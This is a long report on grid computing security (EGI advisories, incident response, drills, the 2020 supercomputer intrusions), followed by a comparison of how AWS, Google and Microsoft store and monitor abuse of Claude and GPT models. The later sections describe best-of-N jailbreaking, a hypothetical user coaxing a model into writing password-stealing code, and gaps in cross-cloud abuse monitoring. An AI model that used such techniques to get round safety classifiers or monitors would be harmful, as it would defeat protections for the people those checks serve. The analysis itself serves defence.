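Copy Fail was the first of at least ten critical kernel flaws for which SVG sent advisories between 30 April and 23 July 2026. On 23 July, EGI SVG (2026) warned of one in the XFS file system. Most of the advisories gave sites seven full days to act. In May, four of the deadlines fell within eleven days.

EGI can set a deadline before every patch is ready by accepting other measures, as it did with the second flaw. On 8 May, when some Linux distributions still had no patched kernel, EGI SVG gave sites until 16 May to patch, apply a workaround or switch off the affected service. The workaround disabled three parts of the kernel that grid machines didn't need. It required no restart, so sites could apply it without interrupting jobs.

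Workarounds save time at first but can add work later. On 10 June, EGI SVG (2026) warned sites that had relied on workarounds for earlier flaws and had not restarted with a recent kernel. A new flaw threatened their machines, which now needed either the postponed restart or another workaround. The group advised sites not to depend on workarounds for long.

The warnings did not always get through. University of Manchester Research IT (2026), which runs machines for a grid site, received the grid's advisory about Copy Fail on a Thursday night. Someone had forwarded the original advisory to the team, but the university's email system rejected it as malware.

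### Moving everybody to the same versions

Grid sites also need middleware, the software that accepts jobs, moves data and connects a site to the rest of the grid. A bad update could break the middleware at hundreds of sites at once, so EGI uses a staged rollout, giving each new version first to a few volunteer sites called early adopters.

It starts after another team has checked the documentation and tested the software against EGI's quality criteria. Each volunteer then installs the update on a working service, where real users put it under load for five to seven days, and sends in a report. A manager accepts or rejects the update, or adds workarounds to the release notes. All sites can get the update from the main software repository only after this step.

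The scheme depends on sites willing to find faults for everyone else. *Software Provision Process for EGI* (David, Borges and colleagues, 2012) reports that the number of early-adopter teams grew from about 25 to 42 in the first year, but that a few countries did a large share of the tests. Volunteers can pick the services that interest them, so EGI also needs volunteers with varied enough interests to cover every component.

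Getting rid of old versions takes much longer than patching. In October 2012, 75 sites were still running services from gLite 3.1, an old middleware release, and 163 ran unsupported services from its successor, gLite 3.2. CERN's *Summary of GDB meeting, October 10, 2012 (LAPP, Annecy)* (2012) records that nobody had the expertise any more to build a patch for them, so a seven-day deadline would have been useless if somebody had found a serious flaw. EGI opened tickets against these sites, and the numbers fell. *EGI Operations report* (Solagna, 2013) lists 44 sites with unsupported middleware in mid-December and 15 in mid-January, excluding three kinds of software that EGI tracked separately.

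EGI applied a fixed calendar to the next big retirement, that of the EMI 2 release. It began warning sites in November 2013 and raised alarms for the old services from March 2014. Support ended in April 2014. Under the rule in EGI's *ROD MW alarm template*, sites had one more month to upgrade or retire the software. After that, they risked suspension if they did not answer, had no acceptable plan or made no progress. Interim results in *UMD 2 / EMI 2 Decommissioning Status* (Aiftimiei, 2014) show that the number of old CREAM services, which accept jobs at a site, dropped from 220 to 87 in the month to 7 April. The number of sites with old worker nodes fell more slowly, from 130 to 90.

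Sometimes EGI's own software was not ready when sites needed to upgrade. Support for the operating system CentOS 7, which many sites used, ended in June 2024. *Middleware migration campaigns* (Paolini, 2024) reported that EGI was urging sites to move to a newer system but had not yet released UMD5, its middleware collection for the latest version, so sites had to gather packages from other repositories. EGI also arranged for Italy's nuclear physics institute to keep supporting VOMS, the service that certifies who belongs to which virtual organisation, until the end of the year. EGI later released UMD5 and asked for a check that would find the remaining CentOS 7 machines.

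### A less uniform grid

SVG began about twenty years ago by checking middleware for flaws, which nobody else was doing. The sites then ran much the same programs, and the group knew the people who wrote them. Sites now run a far wider range of software, most of it from outside. According to Cornwall's 2026 talk, *EGI Software Vulnerability Group (SVG)*, when a report comes in, the group often isn't sure whether any site uses the software and has no expert on it.

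In 2019 Cornwall proposed assembling a separate team for each flaw from people who develop or run the affected software. To find them, SVG needed a list of which services used which software, but none existed. In 2026 the group was still considering how to make one, perhaps starting from the software it had handled in recent years. SVG also asks people who choose software for the grid to join a Deployment Expert Group and help assess flaws in that software.

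Few people now have funding to work on SVG, and much of the work is done on a "best efforts" basis. Between 1 September 2025 and the talk, the group received 41 reports and sent out 20 advisories or alerts, ten of them for critical flaws. Cornwall hoped that this had prevented some incidents but pointed out that nobody can know what would have happened without SVG.

A flaw in outside software can reach the grid indirectly. EGI SVG lists an advisory, dated 2 December 2025, about a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The web interface of Rucio, a program that scientific collaborations use to manage their data, depended on React and contained the same flaw. EGI SVG (2026) gave sites that ran Rucio until 23 February to update it, almost twelve weeks after the React advisory, though it noted that some of them might already have heard about the problem.

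## Research grids: handling an intrusion that crosses sites

Physicists often have accounts at several computing centres, so one stolen login may work at many sites. *Managing grid security incidents* (Wartel, 2009) described the usual pattern on EGEE's grid. An intruder logs in with a stolen account, exploits a flaw to gain full control of the machine, and installs hidden software that collects other people's logins. The intruder then uses those logins to repeat the process on more machines, often at other sites. A site that finds the intruder can close the stolen account on its own machines, but the login may keep working elsewhere until somebody warns the other sites.

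### Closing one account at every site

TeraGrid, a federation of American supercomputing centres, had a simple routine for intrusions that crossed sites. CIC's *Federated Security Incident Response Policy* (2011), a proposal from a group of American universities, describes it. The routine starts when one site notices a login from a suspicious address or a user downloading known attack software. The site's security team closes the user's account there and alerts the teams at the other sites, which close theirs. The teams also check whether other accounts have been used from the same network address, and repeat the process for each one they find.

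The site that discovered the theft then contacts the user, whose details are in a central database. The site asks a fixed set of questions about how the thief might have got the login, and has the user create a new one. Once the user has done so, the site reopens the account and tells the other sites they can do the same.

The proposal also covers users whom a site cannot identify. A university might confirm that somebody is a student there without giving a name. If that student attacks a service, the site may have to block many people from the same university. It can also send the university the time and network address of the attack. The university should investigate and report that it has dealt with the matter. It need not say who the attacker was or what happened to them, and privacy law may forbid it from doing so.

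Some intrusions also crossed from one grid to another. A site reported these to its own grid's security team, which told GRID-SEC, a group with two members from each academic grid. GRID-SEC alerted the other grids' teams, and they warned their sites. By September 2009, GRID-SEC had handled two such incidents, according to Wartel's *Incident response* (2009).

### Four hours to report

EGI's current procedure, SEC01, gives the central team a larger role. A site that suspects an intrusion must tell its local security team, its national security officer and EGI's CSIRT within four hours. Within a day of discovery, it must isolate the affected machines without rebooting them or switching them off, which would destroy evidence in their memory. The site has four working hours to investigate and act on any CSIRT request. A final report is due within a month of the incident's end.

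EGI counts these times in normal local working hours. If an administrator who works from nine to five discovers a break-in at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the report isn't due until noon on Monday, and the intruder has the weekend to try the stolen login at other sites.

The site must also search its logs. In addition to the traceability rules, SEC01 sets how far back the logs should go, if local law allows. Logs of successful logins through SSH, the standard tool for working on a remote machine, should cover the six months before the discovery. Logs for most other services should cover three months.

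The CSIRT's duty officer checks whether the attacker's addresses or methods match a known incident. If they don't, the officer gives the incident a number and warns every site. The warning might include the attacker's network address, so that administrators can search their logs for it. The CSIRT also appoints a coordinator, who has to keep the investigation from stalling and hold a debriefing afterwards.

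Wartel reported that most sites gave no feedback on the alerts in 2009, and wondered whether to assume the best or the worst. A site that doesn't answer may have searched its logs and found nothing, or it may not have searched them.

If the intruder has used a grid identity, the CSIRT puts it on the emergency suspension list. It also agrees with the virtual organisation on suspending the user and stopping their jobs, and asks the identity's owner whether the activity was legitimate. If the credential itself was stolen, the CSIRT tells its issuer. EGEE's 2009 procedure had left each site to check that somebody had contacted the virtual organisation and the certificate issuer. EGI made this the CSIRT's job in a revised procedure, partly because the old one had assigned some tasks to the wrong people. Brillault (2016) presented the revision to EGI's members in *EGI CSIRT Security Incident Handling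 Procedure*.

Incident reports name victims and could show an attacker what the investigators know, so EGI labels them under the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention among security teams in which a colour shows how widely recipients may share a message. The template in EGI's *How to report a security incident* is marked amber, which lets recipients pass it to trusted security teams that need to know. Final reports are amber or red, the strictest label, and EGI wants red information encrypted.

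The green label allows wider sharing among security professionals. CERN's *Incident Report* (2024), which has this label, describes an intrusion at a site that had asked for help with an unusually busy machine. CERN found hidden cryptocurrency-mining software and a script that recorded passwords. The report omits the site's name but lists files and network addresses that other sites can search for.

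### About ten incidents a year

EGEE's grid linked 240 institutions in 45 countries. It had around ten security incidents a year, according to *Security in Amsterdam*, an account of a March 2010 meeting written by SCL, a Serbian member of the grid. Wartel (2010), in *OSCT 6 years of successful security operations!*, reports that none of the incidents came from the grid's own software. They were ordinary break-ins that a university could have suffered without belonging to a grid.

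Nixon (2011), in *IRTF updated*, listed the causes of twelve incidents up to August 2011. Stolen SSH logins played a part in seven. In four others, the intruder guessed a password by trying many, and the last came from a badly configured web server. All four incidents that affected more than one country involved stolen logins. Twelve cases are too few to prove much, but they fit the pattern Wartel described.

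Several later intruders wanted computing power. In September 2015 one took control of machines at LCG-USTC, a Chinese site, and mined bitcoin. Gabriel reported that the incident affected five other sites, not all of them in EGI.

*Security operations* (Gabriel, 2023) describes another case, undated, in which an administrator noticed odd patterns of activity and found mining software. Investigators traced all the jobs to one machine in France and estimated that the jobs had used about 100 core-years, the work of one processor core running for a century. The machine's logs showed a login from a Chinese address as the source, but the network's records did not match, and nobody had ever used that address on the internet. Somebody had planted the evidence after the site reported the incident, and Gabriel attributes the deception to an insider. The insider could rewrite the logs on the machine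 but not the records that others kept. A deployer, router and host that keep separate logs could compare them to detect similar tampering.

Administrators often notice an intrusion by its side effects. At the French laboratory CPPM, an intrusion began on Sunday 27 July 2025, according to LCG-France's *Incident sécurité CPPM 2025* (2025). Staff became suspicious the next day because some web pages no longer worked.

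### The supercomputer intrusions of 2020

On 11 May 2020, ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, disabled user logins because of an intrusion. SecurityWeek reported that jobs already in the queue would still run, but that ARCHER was cancelling all passwords and SSH keys, which are files that let their owners log in without a password. Within days, centres in Germany, Switzerland and Spain also reported incidents, according to Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*.

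Buchmüller (2020), in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*, dates the break-ins at many European supercomputing centres to between November 2019 and March 2020. The intruders stole keys and immediately used those without a passphrase. They also read login records, SSH settings and users' command histories to find other machines those users accessed. Researchers commonly have accounts at several centres, so one unprotected key could let the intruders into another centre.

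On 15 May, EGI's CSIRT published a technical report on two incidents. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) summarises the report, which found that the intruders had logged in from academic networks in Poland and China that they had already broken into. A machine at a university in Kraków appeared in both incidents.

Warnings had reached Britain indirectly. Davenport (2026), who led the response at the University of Bath, recalls in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* that the German centre at Jülich told the German branch of Cray, a supercomputer maker, and Cray's British branch then told ARCHER. Late on 11 May, Bath's supercomputing manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an email about ARCHER, but its subject line did not convey the urgency.

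The Bath team started work the next afternoon and found that one account could be used to reach the university's own supercomputer. The team took the machine offline at 15:27 on 13 May, 40 hours after the manager forwarded the email. That morning Davenport had discovered that the university's mail system was treating messages about the incident as spam. A description of the files to look for arrived just before midnight. The regional centres had kept information to themselves, and Davenport thinks that universities with no link to them were much worse off than Bath.

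Bath's machine returned to service on 22 May, although the team still did not know how the intruders had gained full control. Buchmüller reported finding two attack programs that seemed to be based on published code for known flaws. According to Davenport, the open research community still did not know in June 2026 what the intruders had used.

The motive is also uncertain. EGI said the attackers wanted processors to mine cryptocurrency. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) reported that the University of Edinburgh denied this was true of ARCHER. Davenport suspected that the mining might be camouflage.

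EGI (2020) stated on 20 May that it had no evidence so far of harm to its own data centres. According to VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020), the Flemish supercomputing centres had found nothing wrong, but they cited EGI's report when they decided to cancel every SSH key that users had uploaded before 20 May. The centre at Karlsruhe later made ordinary SSH keys work only within an hour of a login with a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

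### Practising with a simulated attack

Grid security teams had long tested their sites with drills called Security Service Challenges. EGEE ran three series. The first tested whether a site could trace a job, and the second tested whether it could trace the use of stored files. In the third, each site received an alert naming a user and had to treat everything that user did as malicious (EGEE, 2009). Staff compared the time of each report with a target and awarded bonus points for actions such as identifying a particular piece of evidence.

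EGEE rewrote its incident procedure in 2009 to take account of the results. Gabriel reports that after the early drills, EGI and its predecessor began testing contact addresses, because many were out of date, and supplied templates, because reports were poor. They also added response times to the procedure and offered training to administrators who did not know how to examine a hacked machine.

In late May 2011 EGI simulated an attack on 40 sites in 20 countries at once. It used three certificates that it had declared stolen to send harmless jobs, posing as malicious ones, through the pilot system of the ATLAS experiment. The jobs formed a botnet, a group of machines that take orders from one attacker. *Security Update* (Ma, 2011) reports that most sites found the jobs and the identities behind them, but a few failed at first to ban those identities, mostly because of configuration mistakes.

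Removing the users from the virtual organisation did not contain the attack. Revoking their certificates could contain it, but revoking a pilot's certificate might also disrupt the experiment's real work. The coordinator had to handle more than 500 emails in about three days, many of which repeated others. Ma planned to take up the problem of information flow within the CSIRT.

The CSIRT tested every site's contact address for the first time in 2018. It sent a signed email to 272 security contacts and asked them to click a link. EGI CSIRT's *Assessment of the incident response processes in a Distributed Infrastructure* (2019) reports that 66% clicked within an hour and 86% within a day. Two contacts took 39 days, and nine never clicked the link directly. EGI's operations staff helped repair the broken contacts. An AI router could run the same test on its operators with little effort.

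In March 2019, 62 sites took part in a drill with the LHCb experiment, the first that relied on an experiment's records to trace pilot jobs. The organisers submitted the jobs on 11 March. Only two sites reported unusual activity in the next three days, so the organisers made the jobs easier to notice. At 15:15 on 15 March, the CSIRT warned everyone. Five minutes later, some sites blocked the identity they saw in their logs, which was the one LHCb's pilot jobs used. Sites did not realise until 16:20 that they had shut out the whole experiment, according to LCG-France's *SSC-19.03* (2019). EGI's current procedure advises against blocking a pilot identity in most cases.

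A March 2020 exercise forced the European and American teams to cooperate by giving each only part of the evidence. In the *EGI OSG Security drill* (2020), some web addresses led to different pages for investigators in Europe and America. Both teams showed excellent technical skills.

The 2023 drill was more complicated, involving 58 sites and four organisations, including the CMS experiment and the American grid OSG. Sites had to block two stolen identities at 141 gateways. *Security Service Challenge SSC-23.03, challenging incident response of CMS resources* (Crooks, Gabriel and Ellis, 2023) reported that only two people coordinated the response and described this as "heavily understaffed". EGI's central ban worked where sites had set it up, but it did not cover OSG. EGI and OSG had no clear way to hand work over to each other and needed daily meetings.

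During the drill, one team also collected its findings in MISP, a database that lets security teams share signs of an attack without repeated emails. The organisers planned to test how sites could feed this information directly into their monitoring.

### Virtual machines that kept running

EGI developed its procedures for jobs that eventually finish. Its federated cloud instead lets researchers use virtual machines, which behave like complete computers. The user controls the operating system, may leave the machine running for weeks and often starts it from an image, a disk that someone else has prepared. Every machine started from an image has the same security holes as the image. An incident in May 2015 involved a vulnerable image in EGI's own catalogue.

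EGEE had suggested that an administrator might contain an attack by unplugging a computer's network cable, but in a cloud that could cut off other people's virtual machines on the same hardware. Deleting the suspicious virtual machine would destroy the evidence, so the 2016 revision told sites to keep it and identify its image. The CSIRT would then withdraw its endorsement of the image and contact other sites that used it. EGI also began building central tools for managing users and virtual machines across the cloud.

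A drill in July 2017 showed that much remained to be done. The organisers first tested the contacts at twelve cloud sites. All replied within a day, eight in under an hour. About a week later, the organisers started virtual machines at the participating sites that imitated mining and an attack on other computers. Two sites noticed and reported the activity, and the CSIRT warned the rest at 20:01 on 25 July.

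The sites were supposed to reply within four office hours. Gabriel (2017), in *EGI-CSIRT Operational Security*, lists seven that still had to respond. Three replied within about four hours, even though it was evening, but the other four took more than two days, partly because of the holiday season. Two of those four had answered the contact test in under an hour, so a quick reply to a test email is a poor guide to how a site will handle an attack. Gabriel also found that central suspension did not work at all in the federated cloud.

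The problem remained in 2023. For that year's drill, the organisers invented a researcher, obtained a login for them from a cooperating identity service and used it to start virtual machines. Kouřil and Gabriel report in *Simulation of a large-scale security incident* that cancelling the login did not affect machines already running, so the local teams had to stop them one by one. Tokens already issued also stayed valid for a while, a delay that EGI has since addressed on its own login service.

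### Coordination without command

EGI's CSIRT can warn every site within minutes, lend its forensic experts to a small site that has none, and notice that two break-ins in different countries belong to the same attack. But it cannot log in to a site's machines or stop a program there, so the local team has to carry out the response, and the result depends on how good that team is. CERN acknowledged in 2024 that WLCG's 170 sites differed in how well they handled security and in what they could spend on it.

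The central team, EGI CSIRT, was itself thinly spread. Its 2010 founding plan, *The EGI Computer Security and Incident Response Team*, requested 335 person-months over four years, equivalent to seven full-time staff, divided among 28 organisations. The team's entry in a European directory, which TF-CSIRT updated in June 2026, lists its hours as nine to five on weekdays.

The CSIRT also depended on servers it did not run. In April 2019, attackers broke into EGI's wiki through a critical flaw that had been public since 20 March. EGI fixed the flaw on 10 April, 21 days after it became public, although it gives its sites seven days to fix critical flaws. The attack left the CSIRT without its usual email and private wiki. According to Gabriel, it was unclear at first who should handle the incident, because the CSIRT's job was to protect the sites and EGI's back office ran the servers.

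EGI can suspend a site, but the site's own staff have to stop an intruder who is still using its machines to attack others. As of February 2025, the grids were still discussing how to improve the process for suspending sites on security grounds (WLCG, 2025).

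## Claude and GPT models on several clouds: who logs abuse

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their closed models both directly and through large cloud companies, mainly Amazon Web Services (AWS, through its Bedrock service), Google Cloud, and Microsoft (through its Foundry service). The developers can set conditions in their contracts, but the three clouds keep different records of how the same models are used, and customers have to read closely to find out who can see their prompts.

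### The company that sends the bill may not run the model

AWS runs Bedrock itself. It also sells Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for (AWS, 2026). Google Cloud likewise has two Claude services, one run by Google and the other by Anthropic. For the Google-run service, Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* refers customers to Google's rules on data.

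In Foundry, Microsoft monitors OpenAI's GPT models for abuse, but Anthropic runs Claude. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* offers some Claude models on either Microsoft's or Anthropic's machines, and Anthropic operates the service in both cases. Microsoft tells customers that Anthropic is their data processor, the company that handles data on their behalf. Foundry customers therefore pay Microsoft for Claude, while Anthropic monitors for abuse.

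### Amazon's exceptions to storing nothing

Bedrock traditionally stored no prompts or answers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* calls Bedrock's security model "zero operator access", meant to keep AWS staff from seeing customers' text. Automated programs could still check requests against AWS's rules and the model developer's. AWS could also store an image that seemed to show child sexual abuse, have someone review it and report it to the authorities.

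The exceptions for strong models came with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is built on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, but has extra safeguards. Anthropic required 30 days' storage and human review. In its launch post, AWS told customers to turn on "provider_data_share" before using Fable 5. This setting allowed AWS to pass their prompts and answers to Anthropic. In its announcement of the model, AWS had told customers that Bedrock kept their data within AWS's infrastructure.

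The first release on Bedrock lasted three days. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS announced on 12 June that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users to comply with a US export control directive. Fable 5 has since returned.

By November AWS had taken over the reviewing. AWS's *Data retention* describes a new setting, "aws_review", which customers must turn on to use Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2. AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its own staff may read them, but it doesn't send them to Anthropic. The older setting still gives access to these models, but AWS no longer shares data under it. Bedrock rejects requests to Fable from customers who have chosen zero data retention.

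Turning the setting on allows AWS to store data but does not make it store everything. For example, AWS still keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic doesn't require it to.

For OpenAI's models, AWS stores only the requests and answers that a classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days. As of 4 November, this applied to every OpenAI model on Bedrock except four with open weights, so it covers GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and any later closed OpenAI model that AWS sells.

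AWS is less clear about how much its staff may read. On 4 November it limited human review of Fable traffic to what classifiers had flagged, but its late-November page allows review "on any request". AWS may still review only flagged text in practice, though a bank deciding whether to use Fable would want to know which policy it is agreeing to.

### Google sends Anthropic a copy

Google Cloud classes the strongest models from other developers as "Advanced AI", a label that covers every version of Claude Fable and Mythos and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google stores all prompts and answers for these models for up to 30 days. It therefore stores even a harmless question to one of these GPT models, whereas AWS would store it only if a classifier flagged it by mistake.

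Google also requires customers of Fable 5 to let it share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. They have to turn on sharing separately for each location where they use the model. Google then sends the text to Anthropic's trust and safety team in real time, in a way it calls tamper-proof. In July, Anthropic was the only developer on Google's list for this sharing.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, however, tells customers that text stored through Google's platform "stays in GCP" (Google Cloud Platform). Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic's team examines the text inside Google's cloud, but neither company says whether it does. Google's sharing requirement names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it is unclear whether customers of Fable 5.1 and 5.2 must share too.

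Google's statements about where it stores the logs also conflict. Its general rule for Advanced AI is to store them in the region the customer chose, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* specifies storage in the United States for OpenAI's flagship models. A European customer could choose European machines for a GPT model and still have its prompts stored in the United States for 30 days.

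### Microsoft monitors GPT, Anthropic monitors Claude

For GPT models, Microsoft uses software and staff to look for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a customer is breaking its rules. "Managed customers" may apply to have this monitoring changed. According to IntuitionLabs, such a customer can check the result by looking for an entry called ContentLogging, which appears with the value "false" only when Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. If the entry is missing, monitoring is still on.

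When Claude models run on Microsoft's machines, Anthropic stores flagged text on those machines, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. This option isn't available for Fable, which runs only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

All of these services check requests automatically. The table shows what happens by default to text sent to the strongest models, including when customers buy directly from the developers.

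| Model and seller | What is stored | Who may see it | Who can cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, Bedrock | All text, up to 30 days, at AWS | AWS staff, but not Anthropic | AWS |
| Closed GPT models, Bedrock | Flagged text, up to 30 days, at AWS | Automated checks; OpenAI does not receive it | AWS |
| Claude Fable, Google Cloud (run by Google) | All text, up to 30 days, in the customer's chosen region | Google staff if flagged; Anthropic gets a copy, at least for Fable 5 | Google |
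| GPT flagship models, Google Cloud | All text, up to 30 days, in the United States | Google staff if flagged; unclear whether OpenAI gets a copy | Google |
| Claude Fable, Foundry | All text, at least 30 days, at Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers if flagged | Anthropic |
| GPT models, Foundry | Text for abuse monitoring, unless Microsoft has turned storage off | Microsoft staff | Microsoft |
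| Claude Fable, direct | All text, at least 30 days, at Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers if flagged | Anthropic |
| GPT models, direct | Abuse logs, 30 days, at OpenAI | OpenAI staff | OpenAI |

AWS and Google give 30 days as the maximum retention period, while Anthropic gives it as the minimum for the same models on every platform. Anthropic keeps flagged text longer, for up to two years according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. AWS does not say whether it keeps flagged Fable text beyond 30 days, for example while an investigation continues.

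### How a developer's terms reach the customer

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models the company considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic applies the storage rule to these models on every platform that offers them. It added Fable 5.2 to the list on 9 November 2026. Opus 5.5 isn't on the list, so customers using that model keep their existing terms.

Each cloud requires customers to accept the rule. AWS does this through the setting described above, and Google through a contract, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which customers must accept once per project. The addendum lets Google store prompts and answers outside the customer's account, combine them with other data to look for abuse, and have staff read them if necessary. Companies that resell these models must put equivalent duties in their own customers' contracts and give Google the right to enforce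 them. The Open Science Cloud's baseline passes duties along similarly.

Developers also influence who gets an exemption. A Google customer that wants zero data retention for a flagship GPT model asks Google, which forwards the request to OpenAI for approval. Approval for OpenAI's own service doesn't count. AWS considers such requests "in coordination with the model provider", so Anthropic can influence whose Fable prompts AWS stores, even though Anthropic never receives those prompts.

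The stricter terms seem to come from the developers, since Google applies looser ones to one of its own models. Google also logs prompts and answers for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), but it keeps them inside the customer's environment. Its staff are not allowed to read them if the customer has a Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract that replaces Google's standard online terms. The addendum for Claude and GPT has no such exemption.

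A developer can enforce its conditions because it can withdraw the model, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. During the export control episode in June, one request from Anthropic quickly ended access for every Bedrock customer. Despite this control, customers agree in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* that the company is not responsible for Amazon's and Google's platforms.

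### What the terms cost customers

The storage rule's first drawback is that some organisations cannot let an outside company store their text. They can go without the strongest Claude models, seek an exemption, or separate the work that needs Fable from everything else. In Foundry, separating that work requires another Azure subscription, because a subscription with zero data retention can't use Fable. On AWS, a company can enforce zero retention for all its staff, but this also blocks Fable. Microsoft, which sells Fable 5, reportedly restricted its own employees' access because of the storage rule (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*).

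Foundry can keep some Claude requests within the United States, but it has no equivalent zone for customers who need their data to stay in Europe, and it offers Fable only through a global service. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow staff to use Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason.

Google offers a European option for Claude that keeps requests within the European Union and costs 10% more than its global service. Customers who must keep data in a single region, such as one country, can use only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. On AWS, if a customer lets Bedrock send requests to other regions, its logs are stored in whichever region handled the request.

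Storing text also weakens some of the protections companies have built. Many encrypt their cloud data with keys they control, but Google doesn't use those keys for its abuse logs. Companies that use a security perimeter to keep data inside a Google Cloud project must ask Google's support staff before they can share anything with Anthropic.

### One flagged request on Bedrock

Suppose the firm that drafts letters for landlords uses Claude Fable 5.2 through Bedrock. One user asks for a program that steals tenants' passwords, and words the request well enough that the model writes it.

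1. The user sends the request to the firm, which knows who the user is.
2. The firm's software passes the text to AWS. AWS knows which firm sent it, but probably not which user. AWS stores the prompt and the answer, and the answer goes back to the user.
3. Automated checks later flag the stored text and may pass it to an AWS employee, who reads it.
4. AWS emails the address on the firm's account. Its report includes a small sample of prompt IDs, which are reference numbers for the suspicious requests.
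5. The firm looks up those numbers in its own records, finds the user and closes the account.
6. The firm tells AWS what it found and what it has done.

Steps 4 to 6 follow AWS's *Designing Trust and Safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, which asks customers to acknowledge a report within 24 hours. The procedure has two weak points. Bedrock's customer logging is off by default, so a firm that never turned it on may have no record that matches the numbers. AWS's email may also go to an address nobody reads, as happened with some of EGI's security contacts. If the firm doesn't respond, AWS may suspend its access to the model or to all of Bedrock, which would cut off all of the firm's users because of one user.

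The checks in step 3 happen after the user has received the program, so they can only help to stop the user's next attempt. Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which can block a request before the model answers, have to stop the first attempt.

Anthropic isn't involved in these steps. If the firm used Fable 5 through Google's own service, Google would send Anthropic a copy at step 2, and both companies could examine it. In Foundry, Anthropic would receive the request directly and do the checking.

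### The case for each monitor

A cloud provider is well placed to monitor for abuse because it has the customer's billing details and contact address, and usually a history of what else the customer does on its machines. If somebody opens three AWS accounts with one payment card, AWS can connect them. It can also see when a customer tries a request on Claude, is refused, and then tries it on GPT through the same account. Neither developer would see both attempts. A company that already keeps its files with AWS may also find it easier to let AWS review its prompts than to let another company do so.

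The developer knows the model better, including which tricks have defeated its safeguards before. It may also see patterns that no single cloud can. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. Suppose an attacker sends 300 versions to Fable 5, 100 each through AWS, Google and Foundry. AWS can see only its own 100. Anthropic can see the other 200, but it doesn't know about the ones sent through AWS unless AWS tells it.

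Anthropic's main argument for storing text is that some attacks, such as espionage or extortion campaigns, can be detected only by looking across many requests. The same argument favours letting one company see activity on all the clouds. Amazon's current arrangement protects customers' privacy better than the one it introduced in June, but it leaves a gap in what Anthropic can see. AWS could reduce the gap by sending Anthropic a short warning for each flagged request, with the type of abuse and a code for the customer but none of the text. AWS does not say whether it does this.

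### Leaving the logs with the customer

Both developers have since proposed ways to look for patterns without reading customers' text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The customer stores its own prompts and answers, or lets OpenAI store them under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated programs compare related requests and alert the customer if they find a problem. OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can appeal by sharing the text.

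OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September and to publish a technical paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that, until then, outsiders couldn't check whether the system could find patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the text. OpenAI's announcement covers its own service and doesn't explain how the system would work on other companies' clouds.

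*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's plan for a system that covers the clouds. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 organisations, including large American banks. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Anthropic's automated programs search recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials and for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The customer's own staff review the alerts, and no Anthropic employee has to read the text.

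This should work well when an outsider has stolen a company's key, since the company wants to catch the thief. It is less useful when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the customer receives the alert. As partial protection, Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, and it can withdraw the arrangement from a customer that misuses the model.

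Neither company's announcement explains how its programs would compare logs from different customers. Anthropic argues that serious attacks can be spread over many accounts, and OpenAI warns of attackers who coordinate across accounts. If each customer keeps its logs separately, under its own keys, the programs need a way to detect that two customers have sent parts of the same attack. They could compare coded summaries of the requests.

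Eligible customers can use Fable with no storage until Anthropic's system is ready. On Bedrock, this exemption ends on 31 December 2026. Some of Anthropic's largest customers are therefore temporarily exempt from the kind of monitoring it introduced for its strongest models. These customers may be less likely to attack anyone, but thieves have good reason to want their credentials.

### A ban at one cloud

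AWS, Google and Anthropic can each cut off customers of the services they run, but their published rules contain nothing about telling one another when they do. If AWS suspends a firm for misusing Fable, the firm can apply to Google the same day. Google would have no warning, and Anthropic might not recognise the firm, because it receives text from Google but not from AWS. A shared ban list like the grids' would need to cover only three clouds, but they would first have to agree on how to identify a customer and what they may lawfully tell their competitors.

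## Stolen and resold access: misuse that no single operator sees whole

An operator that bans a customer for misuse assumes that the customer sent the requests. This may be wrong if somebody has stolen the customer's API key, a string of characters that the customer's software sends with each request to identify the account. Anyone who has the key can use the model, and the operator will record their requests under the customer's account. Thieves and unauthorised resellers may also use several operators at once, so each operator has only part of the evidence.

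### Storm-2139

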